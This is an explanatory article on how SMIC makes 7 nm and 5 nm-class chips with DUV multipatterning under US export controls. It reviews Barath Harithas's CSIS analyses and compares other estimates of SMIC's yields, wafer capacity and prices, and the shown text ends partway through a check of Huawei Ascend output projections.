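# Barath Harithas on SMIC's 7 nm and 5 nm chip production under US export controls

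## How does SMIC make 7 nm chips without EUV lithography?

Barath Harithas is a former senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where he worked in the Economics Program and the Scholl Chair in International Business. In 2024 and 2025 he wrote about US export controls on chips and how far Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, can advance under them. The controls aim to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), so SMIC's output affects how much AI computing power China can build for itself.

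Names such as 7 nm and 5 nm are commercial labels for generations of chip manufacturing, or nodes, and according to WikiChip they don't correspond to any dimension of the transistor. Most manufacturers print the finest layers at 7 nm and below with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML sells complete EUV machines, and it may not sell them to China. SMIC instead uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nm, and multipatterning, which means building one fine layer from several coarser exposures or added processing steps. In CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Harithas and his co-author Andreas Schumacher compare this to layering several rough stencils to get a detailed picture. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads contract chipmaking, made its own early 7 nm chips the same way.

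### Printing one layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a silicon wafer, a disc 300 mm across. To make a layer, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist. A lithography machine, which ASML's *Lithography principles* describes as essentially a projector, then shines light through a mask that carries the layer's pattern. Its optics shrink the image and focus it on the resist. The machine shifts the wafer and prints another copy, repeating this until copies cover the wafer. A chemical developer washes away part of the resist, an etching tool cuts the exposed pattern into the material below, and the factory moves on to the next layer. After the last layer, it saws the wafer into dies, one for each copy.

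How fine a pattern one exposure can print depends on three quantities. ASML gives the relation, the Rayleigh criterion, in a form that for dense parallel lines reads:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance at which lines repeat, and half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equal. Numerical aperture measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 accounts for everything else in the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the best DUV machines reach an aperture of 1.35. They can exceed 1 only because they project the light through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

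With a k1 of 0.28, which is demanding but workable, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm, so lines repeat about every 80 nm. Lowering k1 further would not help much, since even the theoretical minimum of 0.25 gives a pitch of about 71 nm. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices* also puts the limit of 193 nm light at a 40 nm half-pitch. The tightest pitch that TSMC printed with a single exposure in its first 7 nm process was 76 nm, close to the calculated 80 nm.

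The chips need much closer spacing than that. The table compares WikiChip's figures for TSMC's first 7 nm process, which used only DUV, with measurements of TSMC's 5 nm process from Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*.

| Repeating feature | Pitch at 7 nm | How TSMC printed it at 7 nm | Pitch at 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins (silicon ridges that carry the transistor's current) | 30 nm | Quadruple patterning | 28 nm |
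| Gates (which switch the current) | 57 nm | Double patterning | 51 nm |
| Tightest metal wiring | 40 nm | Double patterning | 28 nm |

SMIC's main 7 nm process, which it calls N+2, has similar wiring. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured a tightest metal pitch of 32.5 nm in the successor process, N+3, which they put at 19% below N+2's. N+2's pitch is therefore about 40 nm, half the tightest pitch that one DUV exposure can print. The 28 nm pitch of a 5 nm chip is closer to a third of that limit, so doubling is no longer enough.

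An EUV machine covers this range far more easily because its wavelength is 14 times shorter, though its aperture is lower, at 0.33 in the standard model. Engineers at the Belgian research institute imec printed lines at a 32 nm pitch in a single EUV exposure in 2017, according to the institute's *EUV lithography weighing the options for future logic and memory applications*. At an aperture of 0.33, that pitch corresponds to a k1 of about 0.39, well above the floor.

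### Double and quadruple patterning

The most direct way to double the density of lines is to print twice. In litho-etch-litho-etch, the factory prints and etches lines 80 nm apart, coats the wafer again, and prints a second set shifted by 40 nm, so each new line falls midway between two old ones. In theory this halves the pitch, as SemiWiki describes. Semiconductor Engineering puts the reduction at only 30% and suggests that 7 nm layers may need three rounds of printing and etching.

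Spacer patterning produces the extra lines without an extra exposure. The factory prints sacrificial "core" lines and deposits a thin, even film over them. It etches straight down until the film remains only on the side walls of each core line, then removes the core. Each core line leaves two thin walls, called spacers, which become the pattern for the layer, so core lines 80 nm apart yield lines 40 nm apart. This is called self-aligned double patterning. Repeating the sequence with the spacers as the new core lines gives four lines for each original one. imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* describes this quadruple version as well established in the industry. Ahmad and Wagner inferred from cross-sections that SMIC makes the fins of N+3 this way, starting with lines 128 nm apart and ending with lines about 32 nm apart.

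The stencil comparison fits litho-etch-litho-etch better than spacer patterning, which relies less on the lithography machine and more on the tools that deposit and etch films. This matters for export controls because a chipmaker without enough good deposition and etching equipment cannot do spacer patterning, however many DUV machines it owns.

Spacers form long, unbroken parallel lines, but a circuit needs short segments with gaps in particular places. The factory has to cut the lines, and at a 40 nm pitch each set of cuts needs its own mask and exposure. Harry Levinson, then head of lithography research at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, told Semiconductor Engineering that he could make good lines and spaces optically. He said the difficulty was in the number and placement of the cuts and in the contact holes between layers.

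### What the extra steps cost

ASML counted 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip made with DUV multipatterning, against 9 with EUV alone. The count is only a rough guide, because it dates from about 2016, before EUV was in mass production, and ASML sells the EUV machines. But DUV multipatterning clearly needs more steps. Each extra pass takes up time on a lithography machine and requires more deposition, etching and inspection, so a factory with a fixed set of machines finishes fewer wafers each month.

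Each exposure also has to line up with the others, and engineers call any misalignment between them overlay error. If two interleaved sets of 20 nm lines should sit 20 nm apart but the second exposure lands 4 nm off, the gaps become 16 nm and 24 nm wide, and the narrow ones are more likely to short-circuit. Spacer patterning avoids this particular error, but the thickness of the film sets the position of each line, so an uneven film produces uneven gaps. The cut masks also still have to be aligned accurately.

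All of this lowers yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work well enough to sell. Small losses at each step compound. If a process has 30 extra steps and 99.5% of dies survive each one, about 86% (0.995^30) survive all 30. If 99% survive each step, the figure falls to 74%. This calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent, and the rest of the process causes further losses.

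Defects ruin a larger share of large dies than small ones, so yield is a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips. If randomly scattered defects spare 80% of small dies, they spare only 26% of dies six times as large, because all six small-die areas must be free of defects (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). Gregory Allen, a CSIS colleague of Harithas, writes in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* that AI chip designers tend to adopt a new node about two years after phone makers, once the defect rate has fallen.

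SemiWiki disputes that DUV is more expensive than EUV. Using cost estimates from 2021, it argues that two DUV exposures cost much less than one EUV exposure and use half the energy, and that even four DUV exposures cost less than two EUV exposures. But this comparison covers only the cost of patterning a wafer. It leaves out dies ruined by misalignment and output lost to slower production, which may be larger costs for SMIC. TSMC already had a working DUV process at 7 nm when it introduced EUV for four critical layers of a later version, which also suggests that these other costs matter.

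Analysts usually state a factory's capacity in wafers per month. Multiplying that figure by the number of dies on a wafer and then by the yield gives the number of working chips. Allen assumes 550 phone processors per wafer, so a line that runs 10,000 wafers a month at a 50% yield would produce 2.75 million working chips a month. SMIC's 7 nm capacity can also change, because the company can move much of its equipment between 14 nm and 7 nm production, and an estimate for "advanced" capacity may cover both.

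### The export controls

SMIC's lack of EUV machines goes back to the first Trump administration. Industry sources told Allen that ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China, and SMIC planned to develop its process with imec's help. In early 2020, the US government reportedly reached an informal agreement with the Dutch government to block the sales.

In December 2020 the US Commerce Department added SMIC to its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a license before they export US technology to a listed company. The department said it would presumptively refuse licenses for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Very little equipment met that description, because nearly every tool that works at 10 nm also works at 14 nm. Chipmakers sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment between the two. Officials approved 188 licenses worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's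 suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, according to a Reuters analysis that CSIS cites. SMIC could therefore buy most of what a 7 nm line needs, apart from EUV machines.

The Biden administration's rules of October 7, 2022 were much broader. They cut off US equipment, parts and expert services to any Chinese factory making logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at 16 nm or below, with a presumption that officials would refuse a license. Allen thinks the aim was to push Chinese chipmaking back to a level before 14 nm. But SMIC could still buy from other countries. In March 2023, the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of its most advanced DUV machines, which Harithas and Schumacher identify as ASML's NXT:2000i. The Dutch rules didn't take effect until that September, and ASML could complete deliveries it already had licenses for until January 1, 2024.

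Chinese buyers used the interval to import more chipmaking equipment. China imported $5.0 billion of it in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. The US did not impose controls aimed specifically at multipatterning tools until December 2024.

### Two chips that revealed the process

SMIC never announced that it could make 7 nm chips. The news came in 2022 from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to learn how they were made. Its *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* concluded that SMIC appeared to have used 7 nm technology in the processor of a Bitcoin-mining machine. Chips of this type had been in production since July 2021, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s top chip maker SMIC may have achieved tech breakthrough, experts say*. SMIC declined to comment, and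 its financial reports still listed 14 nm as its most advanced process.

It was debatable whether the mining chip counted as 7 nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, pointed out that its fins were further apart than those of TSMC's 10 nm process, and that its gate and metal pitches only matched that process. But SMIC had packed its basic circuit blocks into a compact layout that TSMC reached only at 7 nm. A mining chip is an easy first product because it has none of the dense on-chip memory that a phone processor needs. TechInsights itself said only that the chip might lead to "a true 7nm process".

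The Huawei Mate 60 Pro largely settled whether SMIC could make 7 nm chips. Huawei launched the phone on August 29, 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. TechInsights took one apart and found a 107 mm² processor, the Kirin 9000s, made on SMIC's N+2 process. Its features were smaller than those of SMIC's 14 nm process and larger than those of 5 nm chips, and the spacing of its gates, fins and lower metal layers matched 7 nm. The chip was a full phone processor with a built-in 5G modem, and Huawei meant to sell millions of the phones.

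Harithas and Schumacher treat the phone as the most dramatic example of Washington underestimating China's ability to work around technical thresholds. But the phone is a less direct test of the October 2022 rules than it may seem. CSIS notes that SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020 and already owned most of the equipment. According to Allen, SMIC in 2021 mainly lacked practice in running that equipment reliably at scale. It has since moved on to N+3, still without EUV, though TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that process significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

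## What does Harithas say about SMIC's production?

Harithas explains how SMIC reached 7 nm and why outsiders will struggle to measure its progress, but he doesn't give SMIC's yield percentage, wafer count or cost per chip. His only output figure is SemiAnalysis's projection of how many AI chips Huawei will have made. He doesn't discuss N+3.

These findings rest on four CSIS texts. *From Reaction to Strategy* came out on October 29, 2024, and *Where the Chips Fall* on December 12. *The AI Diffusion Framework* dates from early 2025, since it mentions a blog post of February 4 that year. The date of *Securing the AGI Laurel* is uncertain, but Harithas probably wrote it around the end of 2024, because he treats totals for the end of that year as projections and never mentions the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which comes up repeatedly in *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

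He may have given figures elsewhere, such as in interviews. His other CSIS work from 2024 includes *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* and *Anatomy of a Technology Blockade*, which deal with smuggling and US investment in China.

### Method

In *Where the Chips Fall*, Harithas and Schumacher describe multipatterning as a workaround that TSMC had already used. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Harithas writes that SMIC's 7 nm production in 2022 went "well beyond what experts thought possible". The two statements seem to conflict, because experts would have had little reason to doubt a method that had already worked in commercial production.

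These claims are consistent if the experts doubted SMIC's ability to use the technique rather than the technique itself. Unlike TSMC, SMIC was subject to US license requirements, and it had announced no process more advanced than 14 nm. Harithas doesn't name the experts or say what they predicted. Even if that was their doubt, he probably overstates the surprise. By December 2020, US officials had considered the possibility that SMIC would make more advanced chips, since their licensing policy for the company singled out equipment for 10 nm and below.

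Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel* dates SMIC's 7 nm production to 2022, while *Where the Chips Fall* illustrates it with Huawei's 2023 phone. TechInsights identified the Bitcoin-mining chip in 2022, but SMIC had started making it before that year.

Harithas and Schumacher count the phone among the "technical gaps" in the 2022 controls, alongside the limits on AI chips that Nvidia could sell to China. Those limits covered chips that combined high processing power with links to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more, so Nvidia designed the A800 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. SMIC instead went past the 14/16 nm threshold, using machines that can make chips on either side of it. Officials can fix the Nvidia problem by redrawing the threshold, as they did in October 2023, but a lower node threshold would not stop SMIC from using the DUV machines it already owns.

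Harithas expects China to keep using such workarounds with older DUV tools. He mentions 5 nm production only in connection with EUV, and doesn't consider making 5 nm-class chips with DUV alone, as SMIC did with N+3. He writes in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that Huawei is reportedly testing a prototype EUV machine, and aims to make 5 nm chips with it by 2026 and reach volume production by 2027. The prototype produces EUV light by firing lasers at tin droplets, much as ASML's machines do. Huawei is also reportedly exploring steady-state microbunching, which would generate continuous EUV light from an electron beam, though Harithas thinks this would take breakthroughs in several technologies.

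He also warns analysts against assuming that China must move from DUV to EUV at all. He cites the 1980s, when engineers thought optical lithography was nearing its limit at about 1,000 nm and IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography, but optical lithography kept improving. The episode is good evidence that experts misjudge a technology's limits, but weak evidence that China will find an exotic alternative, because X-ray lithography did not replace optical lithography. It better fits SMIC's actual approach of pushing old machines further than most people expected.

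### Yield and secrecy

Harithas's main claim about yields is that they will stay hidden from outsiders, and he expects the same of manufacturing capacity. *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the weaker side in a contest gains by hiding both its weaknesses and its strengths. China would also have reason to conceal a breakthrough until it was fully developed, because announcing it early could provoke tougher US measures. Harithas concludes that the United States may learn of major Chinese advances one to two years late.

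The history of SMIC's 7 nm chips only partly supports this. The delay for the mining chip was around a year, at the short end of his range. Huawei, by contrast, put the N+2 processor in a phone that anyone could buy and take apart. SMIC must have been making the processor for some months before the launch, but a company that wants to sell millions of chips can't hide the process for long.

Yield is much easier to hide than the process. TechInsights could measure the spacing of gates and wires on a finished chip, but a teardown can't show how many dies failed for each one that worked, because the failed dies stay at the factory. Harithas's argument is therefore stronger for yield and capacity than for the node SMIC has reached.

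But SMIC could have its own reasons to keep its yields secret, apart from any national strategy. Chipmakers in other countries also guard their yields, because customers could use them to negotiate prices and competitors could use them to judge a chipmaker's progress. SMIC also risks more sanctions if it reveals evidence of success. Harithas's prediction could therefore be right even if Beijing has never told SMIC to conceal anything.

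SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes yields on SMIC's 7 nm-class processes as poor. Harithas doesn't discuss whether yields are good or bad, but he relies on the same firm's projections of chip output, which depend on assumptions about yield and capacity. He gives no error margins for these projections, though they should be wide if yield and capacity are as opaque as he believes.

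### Capacity and the Ascend projections

The projections concern Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Harithas uses SemiAnalysis data to estimate how many AI accelerators, or processors specialized for AI, China will have by the end of 2025:

| Source of chips | Projected number |
|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 and H800, sold before the 2023 ban | 790,000 |
| Nvidia H20 and B20, 2024–2025 | 1.9 million |
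| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C, 2024–2025 | 1.9 million |
| Total | about 4.6 million |

One heading gives the total as 4.8 million, but the parts add up to 4.6 million, the number Harithas uses elsewhere. The total leaves out smuggled chips. Huawei's chips make up about 41% of it, so on these figures China would still get most of its accelerators from an American company.

*The AI Diffusion Framework* projects 1.8 million for Huawei by the end of 2025. Harithas again credits SemiAnalysis and doesn't explain the small change. He compares the figure with 14.3 million accelerators in the United States, a ratio of about 8 to 1. The ratio in *Securing the AGI Laurel* is only about 3 to 1 because he includes the Nvidia chips that China bought. That makes it a better guide to what China can use, though the 8 to 1 ratio is a better guide to what China can make.

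Neither number measures SMIC's output. The 910C contains two 910B-class dies, so a million chips could contain anywhere from one to two million dies, depending on how many are 910Cs. Huawei also obtained about 3 million 7 nm dies from TSMC in violation of US controls, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), so many of the projected chips may contain no dies from SMIC. Harithas doesn't mention the TSMC dies in either text.

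He uses the projection in *The AI Diffusion Framework* to argue that Huawei can't replace Nvidia in the short term. He puts Huawei "at least one to two generations behind" in both chip performance and fabrication capacity. For performance, he cites the historian Chris Miller, who puts Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280–400 teraflops (trillions of calculations per second) and Nvidia's best Blackwell chips at 2,250, or 5.6 to 8 times as many. He also cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that only two of 263 AI models with known hardware used Ascend chips.

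This evidence is more about Huawei than about SMIC. An AI chip's speed depends on its design, packaging and manufacturing, and developers may avoid Ascend because their software already runs on Nvidia chips. The comparison also uses the 910B, although Harithas's output figure includes the 910C. If joining two dies doubles the speed, the gap halves. On capacity, Harithas doesn't explain what being a generation behind would mean, or whether the shortage comes from low yield, too few machines or something else.

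Harithas cautions that in the medium to long term, state-backed capital and the pressure to buy Chinese products might close or nearly close the gap between China's chips and Nvidia's. He gives no year and doesn't say how far SMIC's process would have to improve.

### Cost

None of the four texts estimates what SMIC spends on a wafer or a chip, or compares its costs with TSMC's. The prices Harithas quotes are for products China would like to buy. In *From Reaction to Strategy*, he values a leading Nvidia chip at about $40,000 and one of ASML's most advanced EUV machines at $350 million.

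Harithas argues that chips are far easier to smuggle than lithography machines. Nvidia shipped more than a million leading-edge chips in 2023, and 609 of them fit in a single freight box. ASML sold 53 EUV machines that year, and each one takes 13 truck-sized containers to ship and needs continuing support from ASML. He concludes that controls on chips can at best raise China's purchase costs in the short run, and that officials should concentrate on equipment, spare parts, servicing and design software.

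Harithas judges the export controls by whether they keep China from manufacturing advanced chips at scale, so SMIC's production volume matters more than the name of its node. His account has a serious gap because it lacks figures for yield, capacity and cost. Without them, nobody can tell how close SMIC is to producing at scale.

### Gaps in the controls

The clearest example of SMIC benefiting from a gap in the US controls involves two of its factories. The controls targeted leading-edge production, so a supplier barred from selling to a factory making advanced chips could still sell to one making older chips. Harithas and Schumacher write that SMIC had one of each and connected them with a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the two. In practice the buildings worked as a single factory, because SMIC could send a wafer across for a processing step on a tool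 sold for older chips, then bring it back.

Harithas doesn't say how many wafers crossed the bridge or which tools SMIC used this way. The case shows a weakness in the rules, but not how much extra output SMIC got from it.

The Commerce Department responded in December 2024 with Red Flag 27, a warning sign that exporters must investigate before going ahead with a sale. It applies to factories physically connected to a site that makes advanced chips. Harithas and Schumacher write that it ensures no covered transactions take place with these factories. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes the new red-flag guidance more modestly, as requiring stricter checks by exporters. On that description, the rule works only if suppliers find out how a customer's buildings are connected and act on what they learn.

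The controls also had a gap for equipment built abroad. A toolmaker that couldn't ship a machine from the United States to an advanced Chinese factory could legally ship the same machine from a foreign plant, even to a company on the Entity List such as SMIC, as long as no US person helped to make, sell, install or service it. The December rules extended US jurisdiction to foreign-made equipment if its manufacturer relied on US technology, software or tools. Under a related provision, a single US chip can be enough to bring equipment under US control.

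The same rules created a category for "node-agnostic" tools, which can be used to make both older and advanced chips. Harithas and Schumacher say the category is aimed particularly at multipatterning, the method SMIC uses. Because it covers the tools themselves, it addresses that method more directly than a node threshold could. The rules also cover nanoimprint lithography, a developing technology that might offer another way around the restrictions.

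Officials also added 140 companies to the Entity List, including SwaySure and Qingdao Si'En, two firms in Huawei's network that had faced few or no restrictions. They banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the HBM2E generation upward. HBM is stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Huawei's best AI chips still used HBM2E from Samsung, and Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered making it. A memory shortage could therefore limit Ascend production even if SMIC made enough working dies.

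Most of these gaps probably affected how many 7 nm chips SMIC could make rather than whether it could make them, since it already owned most of the equipment before October 2022. The gaps let SMIC add machines over the next two years, and it kept the machines that had arrived before the December 2024 rules.

Harithas and Schumacher thought the rules' success depended on other countries. Japan, home to Tokyo Electron, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, had adopted equivalent restrictions, and Washington offered exemptions to governments that did so. But they worried that political instability in South Korea, Japan and Germany would make firm commitments difficult, and that aggressive US tariffs could drive allies away.

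## How do other analysts' figures compare with his?

Other analysts have published the yield, capacity and price figures that Harithas leaves out. Their estimates come from anonymous insiders, suppliers and models, and several were reported second-hand. Later data suggest that his one output figure, 1.9 million Ascend chips over 2024 and 2025, was too high. Many of the chips Huawei did ship also contain dies made by TSMC.

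### Yield

Gregory Allen gives the most detailed estimate, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from March 2025. Huawei's Ascend 910B die measures 665.61 mm², so about 80 fit on a wafer. A source told Allen that about 16 of the 80 work fully, which is a yield of 20%. In February 2025, the Financial Times had reported a yield of about 40% for SMIC's AI chips, citing two anonymous people, but Allen's industry sources said this was wrong. He suggests the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work at reduced performance.

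LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, from mid-2025, includes two more estimates. One is from Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, who drew on supply-chain checks. The other is from the consultant Sam Wang, who modeled a phone processor and two sizes of AI chip. A forecast by Morgan Stanley is harder to verify, because Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* takes it from a snippet of the bank's report that someone posted on social media. The oldest figures in the table are the opinions of unnamed chip engineers, reported in Asia Times.

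| Source | Date | Chip type | Yield at 7 nm | Yield at 5 nm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Times | Feb 2024 | Not stated | 50% | 30–40% | Engineers' opinion |
| Financial Times, via CSIS | Feb 2025 | AI chips | About 40% | – | Two insiders |
| Allen, CSIS | Mar 2025 | Ascend 910B die | About 20% | – | Insider |
| Allen, CSIS | Mar 2025 | Phone processors | 50–70% | – | Not stated |
| TD Cowen, via LaPedus | Mid-2025 | Phone chips, from the context | 60–70% | Below 20% (pilot line) | Supply-chain checks |
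| Wang, via LaPedus | Mid-2025 | Phone chip to large AI chip | 46% to 25% | 36% to 15% | Model |
| Morgan Stanley, via Zafar | 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30%, rising to 70% by 2027 | – | Bank forecast |

Allen's 20% and TD Cowen's 60–70% look incompatible, but most of the difference comes from the size of the chips. If defects land at random across a wafer, the chance that a die has none is:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

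A 20% yield on a 6.656 cm² die implies a defect density of about 0.24 defects per cm². The table applies that density to other dies.

| Die | Area | Yield at 0.24 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 665 mm² | 20% |
| Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 AI chip (each of two dies) | About 400 mm² | 38% |
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | About 140 mm² | 71% |
| Kirin 9000s phone processor | 107 mm² | 77% |

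The 107 mm² figure is for the 2023 phone processor. Huawei's later processors are larger. Ahmad and Wagner put the Kirin 9030 at about 140 mm² and found that the 9020 has nearly the same area, so 71% is the better comparison for phone chips made in 2025.

Applied in reverse, the formula converts a 60–70% yield on a 140 mm² phone chip to 9–18% on an Ascend 910B die, so TD Cowen's figure is broadly consistent with Allen's 20%. The 40% reported in the Financial Times would imply a phone-chip yield of about 82%, higher than any of the phone estimates. This makes Allen's figure more believable for early 2025, though it rests on a single source.

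Morgan Stanley's 30% figure could reflect improvement later that year, but its forecast of 70% by 2027 seems optimistic. According to Allen, only about 41.5% of Nvidia's chips were free of defects when the company moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, while Apple's much smaller phone processor yielded over 90% at a similar defect rate. He expects SMIC's yield to rise well above 20% but not to match TSMC's best, which TSMC achieved with EUV.

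Epoch AI notes that Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950, probably to improve yield. About 143 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, and at a 38% yield about 54 would work, providing about twice as much working silicon per wafer as 16 working large dies. But the 950 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process, whose defect density is probably higher, so the gain may be smaller.

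The formula leaves out several things:

- **Partly defective chips.** It counts any die with a defect as a failure. Nvidia builds spare parts into its chips and can switch off a damaged section, then sell the chip as a slower model. Allen writes that Huawei's customers have little demand for such chips.
- **Clustered defects.** Real defects tend to bunch together, which leaves more large dies untouched than the formula predicts.
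- **Losses unrelated to size.** A badly aligned exposure can ruin small and large dies alike. Wang's yields fall only from 46% to 25% between a phone chip and a large AI chip, a much gentler drop than the formula gives, so his model probably includes losses of this sort.
- **Packaging.** Allen's sources said that only about 75% of 910Cs survive the step that joins two dies with their memory.

The 5 nm estimates are weaker. TD Cowen's figure describes a pilot line, and Wang's depends on assumptions that LaPedus doesn't list. In the more recent *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights expects low yields for large AI chips on N+3 but gives no percentage.

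### Capacity

Allen reported that SMIC was making about 20,000 7 nm wafers a month and aimed to reach 50,000 by the end of 2025. According to his CSIS report, the company already had enough DUV machines for 85,000 wafers a month across its 14 nm and 7 nm factories, but it was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection.

SMIC got many of those tools from other Chinese companies. SiEn, Pensun and a Huawei factory in Dongguan had bought them legally, and SiEn and Pensun had told suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm. Allen's sources said SMIC negotiated in late 2024 to take over the equipment and completed the deal in early 2025. The next limit was floor space, since SMIC had planned the factory that makes its 7 nm chips for only about 42,500 wafers a month.

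In September 2025, SemiAnalysis predicted a similar expansion and called its forecast conservative. In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a much lower starting point, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

| Source | Date | What it covers | Wafers per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, CSIS | Mar 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm | 20,000; target of 50,000 by end of 2025 | Insiders |
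| TD Cowen, via LaPedus | Mid-2025 | SMIC, 7 nm | 20,000, of which Huawei had 15,000 | Supply-chain checks |
| Morgan Stanley, via Zafar | 2025 | SMIC, AI chips only | 7,000 in 2025; 18,000 by 2027 | Bank forecast |
| SemiAnalysis | Sept 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | Forecast |
| Nikkei, via TrendForce | Feb 2026 | All of China, 7 nm and 5 nm class | Under 20,000; goal of 100,000 in one to two years | Unnamed sources |

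Every figure in the table that describes production at the time is about 20,000 or less, and the higher ones are targets or forecasts. The sources conflict over the end of 2025, when SemiAnalysis expected SMIC alone to have a capacity of 45,000, while Nikkei put the whole country below 20,000 two months later. Part of the gap may come from what they counted. TrendForce describes Nikkei's figure as output, and SMIC could have installed machines that weren't yet producing. But if SMIC had reached 45,000, more than half of its advanced capacity would have been idle while Chinese chip designers were short of it.

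Chinese AI chipmakers were still short of SMIC's 7 nm capacity in mid-2026. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls that capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, though that figure includes its much older processes. Nikkei's number therefore seems closer to SMIC's actual output, and the company probably missed its 50,000 target.

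*The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gives a far higher figure based on a count of machines. It estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion DUV machines from ASML in 2024, each able to make up to 2.4 million passes over wafers a year, and concludes that these could support "several million" 7 nm-class wafers. At 100 passes per wafer, the machines could process about 180,000 wafers a month. But this is an upper limit for lithography alone. It assumes that the machines run nonstop and make no older chips, and it ignores the shortage of other tools that Allen describes.

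SMIC's capacity may also become a poorer guide to China's total capacity. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its rival Hua Hong at the government's direction. The goal of 100,000 wafers reported by Nikkei includes Hua Hong and several factories linked to Huawei.

### Price and cost

In the best-known price estimate, from February 2024, three people close to Chinese chip designers told the Financial Times that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. The Financial Times also reported that SMIC's 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's.

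Similar numbers have reappeared since then, with small changes:

- An analyst at Kiwoom Securities, a South Korean firm, expected SMIC's 5 nm process to yield less than a third of TSMC's and cost customers 50% more, according to an article reposted on SemiWiki.
- In March 2025, T0@st, in *SMIC Reportedly On Track to Finalize 5 nm Process in 2025*, quoted a social media summary of a Kiwoom report. It said that SMIC's 5 nm cost was 40–50% higher than TSMC's and its yield "roughly one-third".
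- In April 2026, the American Enterprise Institute wrote that SMIC's 5 nm process was 40–50% more expensive, with yields as low as 20%. Its only source was T0@st's article, which doesn't contain the 20% figure.

Kiwoom's numbers match the Financial Times report so closely that they probably come from it, though Kiwoom may have had its own sources. The American Enterprise Institute's figures are therefore not a new estimate for 2026. As the figures were repeated, a price for both nodes became a cost for 5 nm, and a yield comparison for 7 nm became one for 5 nm.

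SMIC's prices can differ widely from its costs. It can charge Huawei more than a competitive price because Huawei has no legal way to buy from TSMC, and state support could let it charge less than its costs. The Tom's Hardware account also doesn't make clear whether the 40–50% premium applies to a wafer or to a working chip. If it applies to a wafer and SMIC's yield is a third of TSMC's, each working chip costs the customer 4.2 to 4.5 times as much. If it applies to a working chip, the price already reflects the low yield.

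Morgan Stanley's figures are more likely prices for finished accelerators than SMIC's charges. According to Zafar, they put Huawei's 2025 cost at RMB 50,000 for a 910B and RMB 110,000 for a 910C. If SMIC charged RMB 50,000 for each 910B die, a wafer with 78 dies and a 30% yield would be worth about RMB 1.2 million, and 7,000 wafers a month would bring in about $3.4 billion a quarter. SMIC's revenue from all its products didn't reach $3 billion a quarter until 2026.

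The 2024 premium is also out of date. James reports that SMIC was raising its wafer prices in August 2026. Ahmad and Wagner find that N+3 needs more masks and tighter alignment than N+2, which should raise its cost, but they don't give an amount.

### Was the Ascend projection realistic?

These estimates can be used to check the figure of 1.9 million Ascend chips that Harithas took from SemiAnalysis. At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would need about 119,000 wafers over two years, or 5,000 a month, to supply one die per chip. If every chip were a 910C, which has two dies, SMIC would need 10,000 wafers a month, or about 13,000 to make up for packaging losses.

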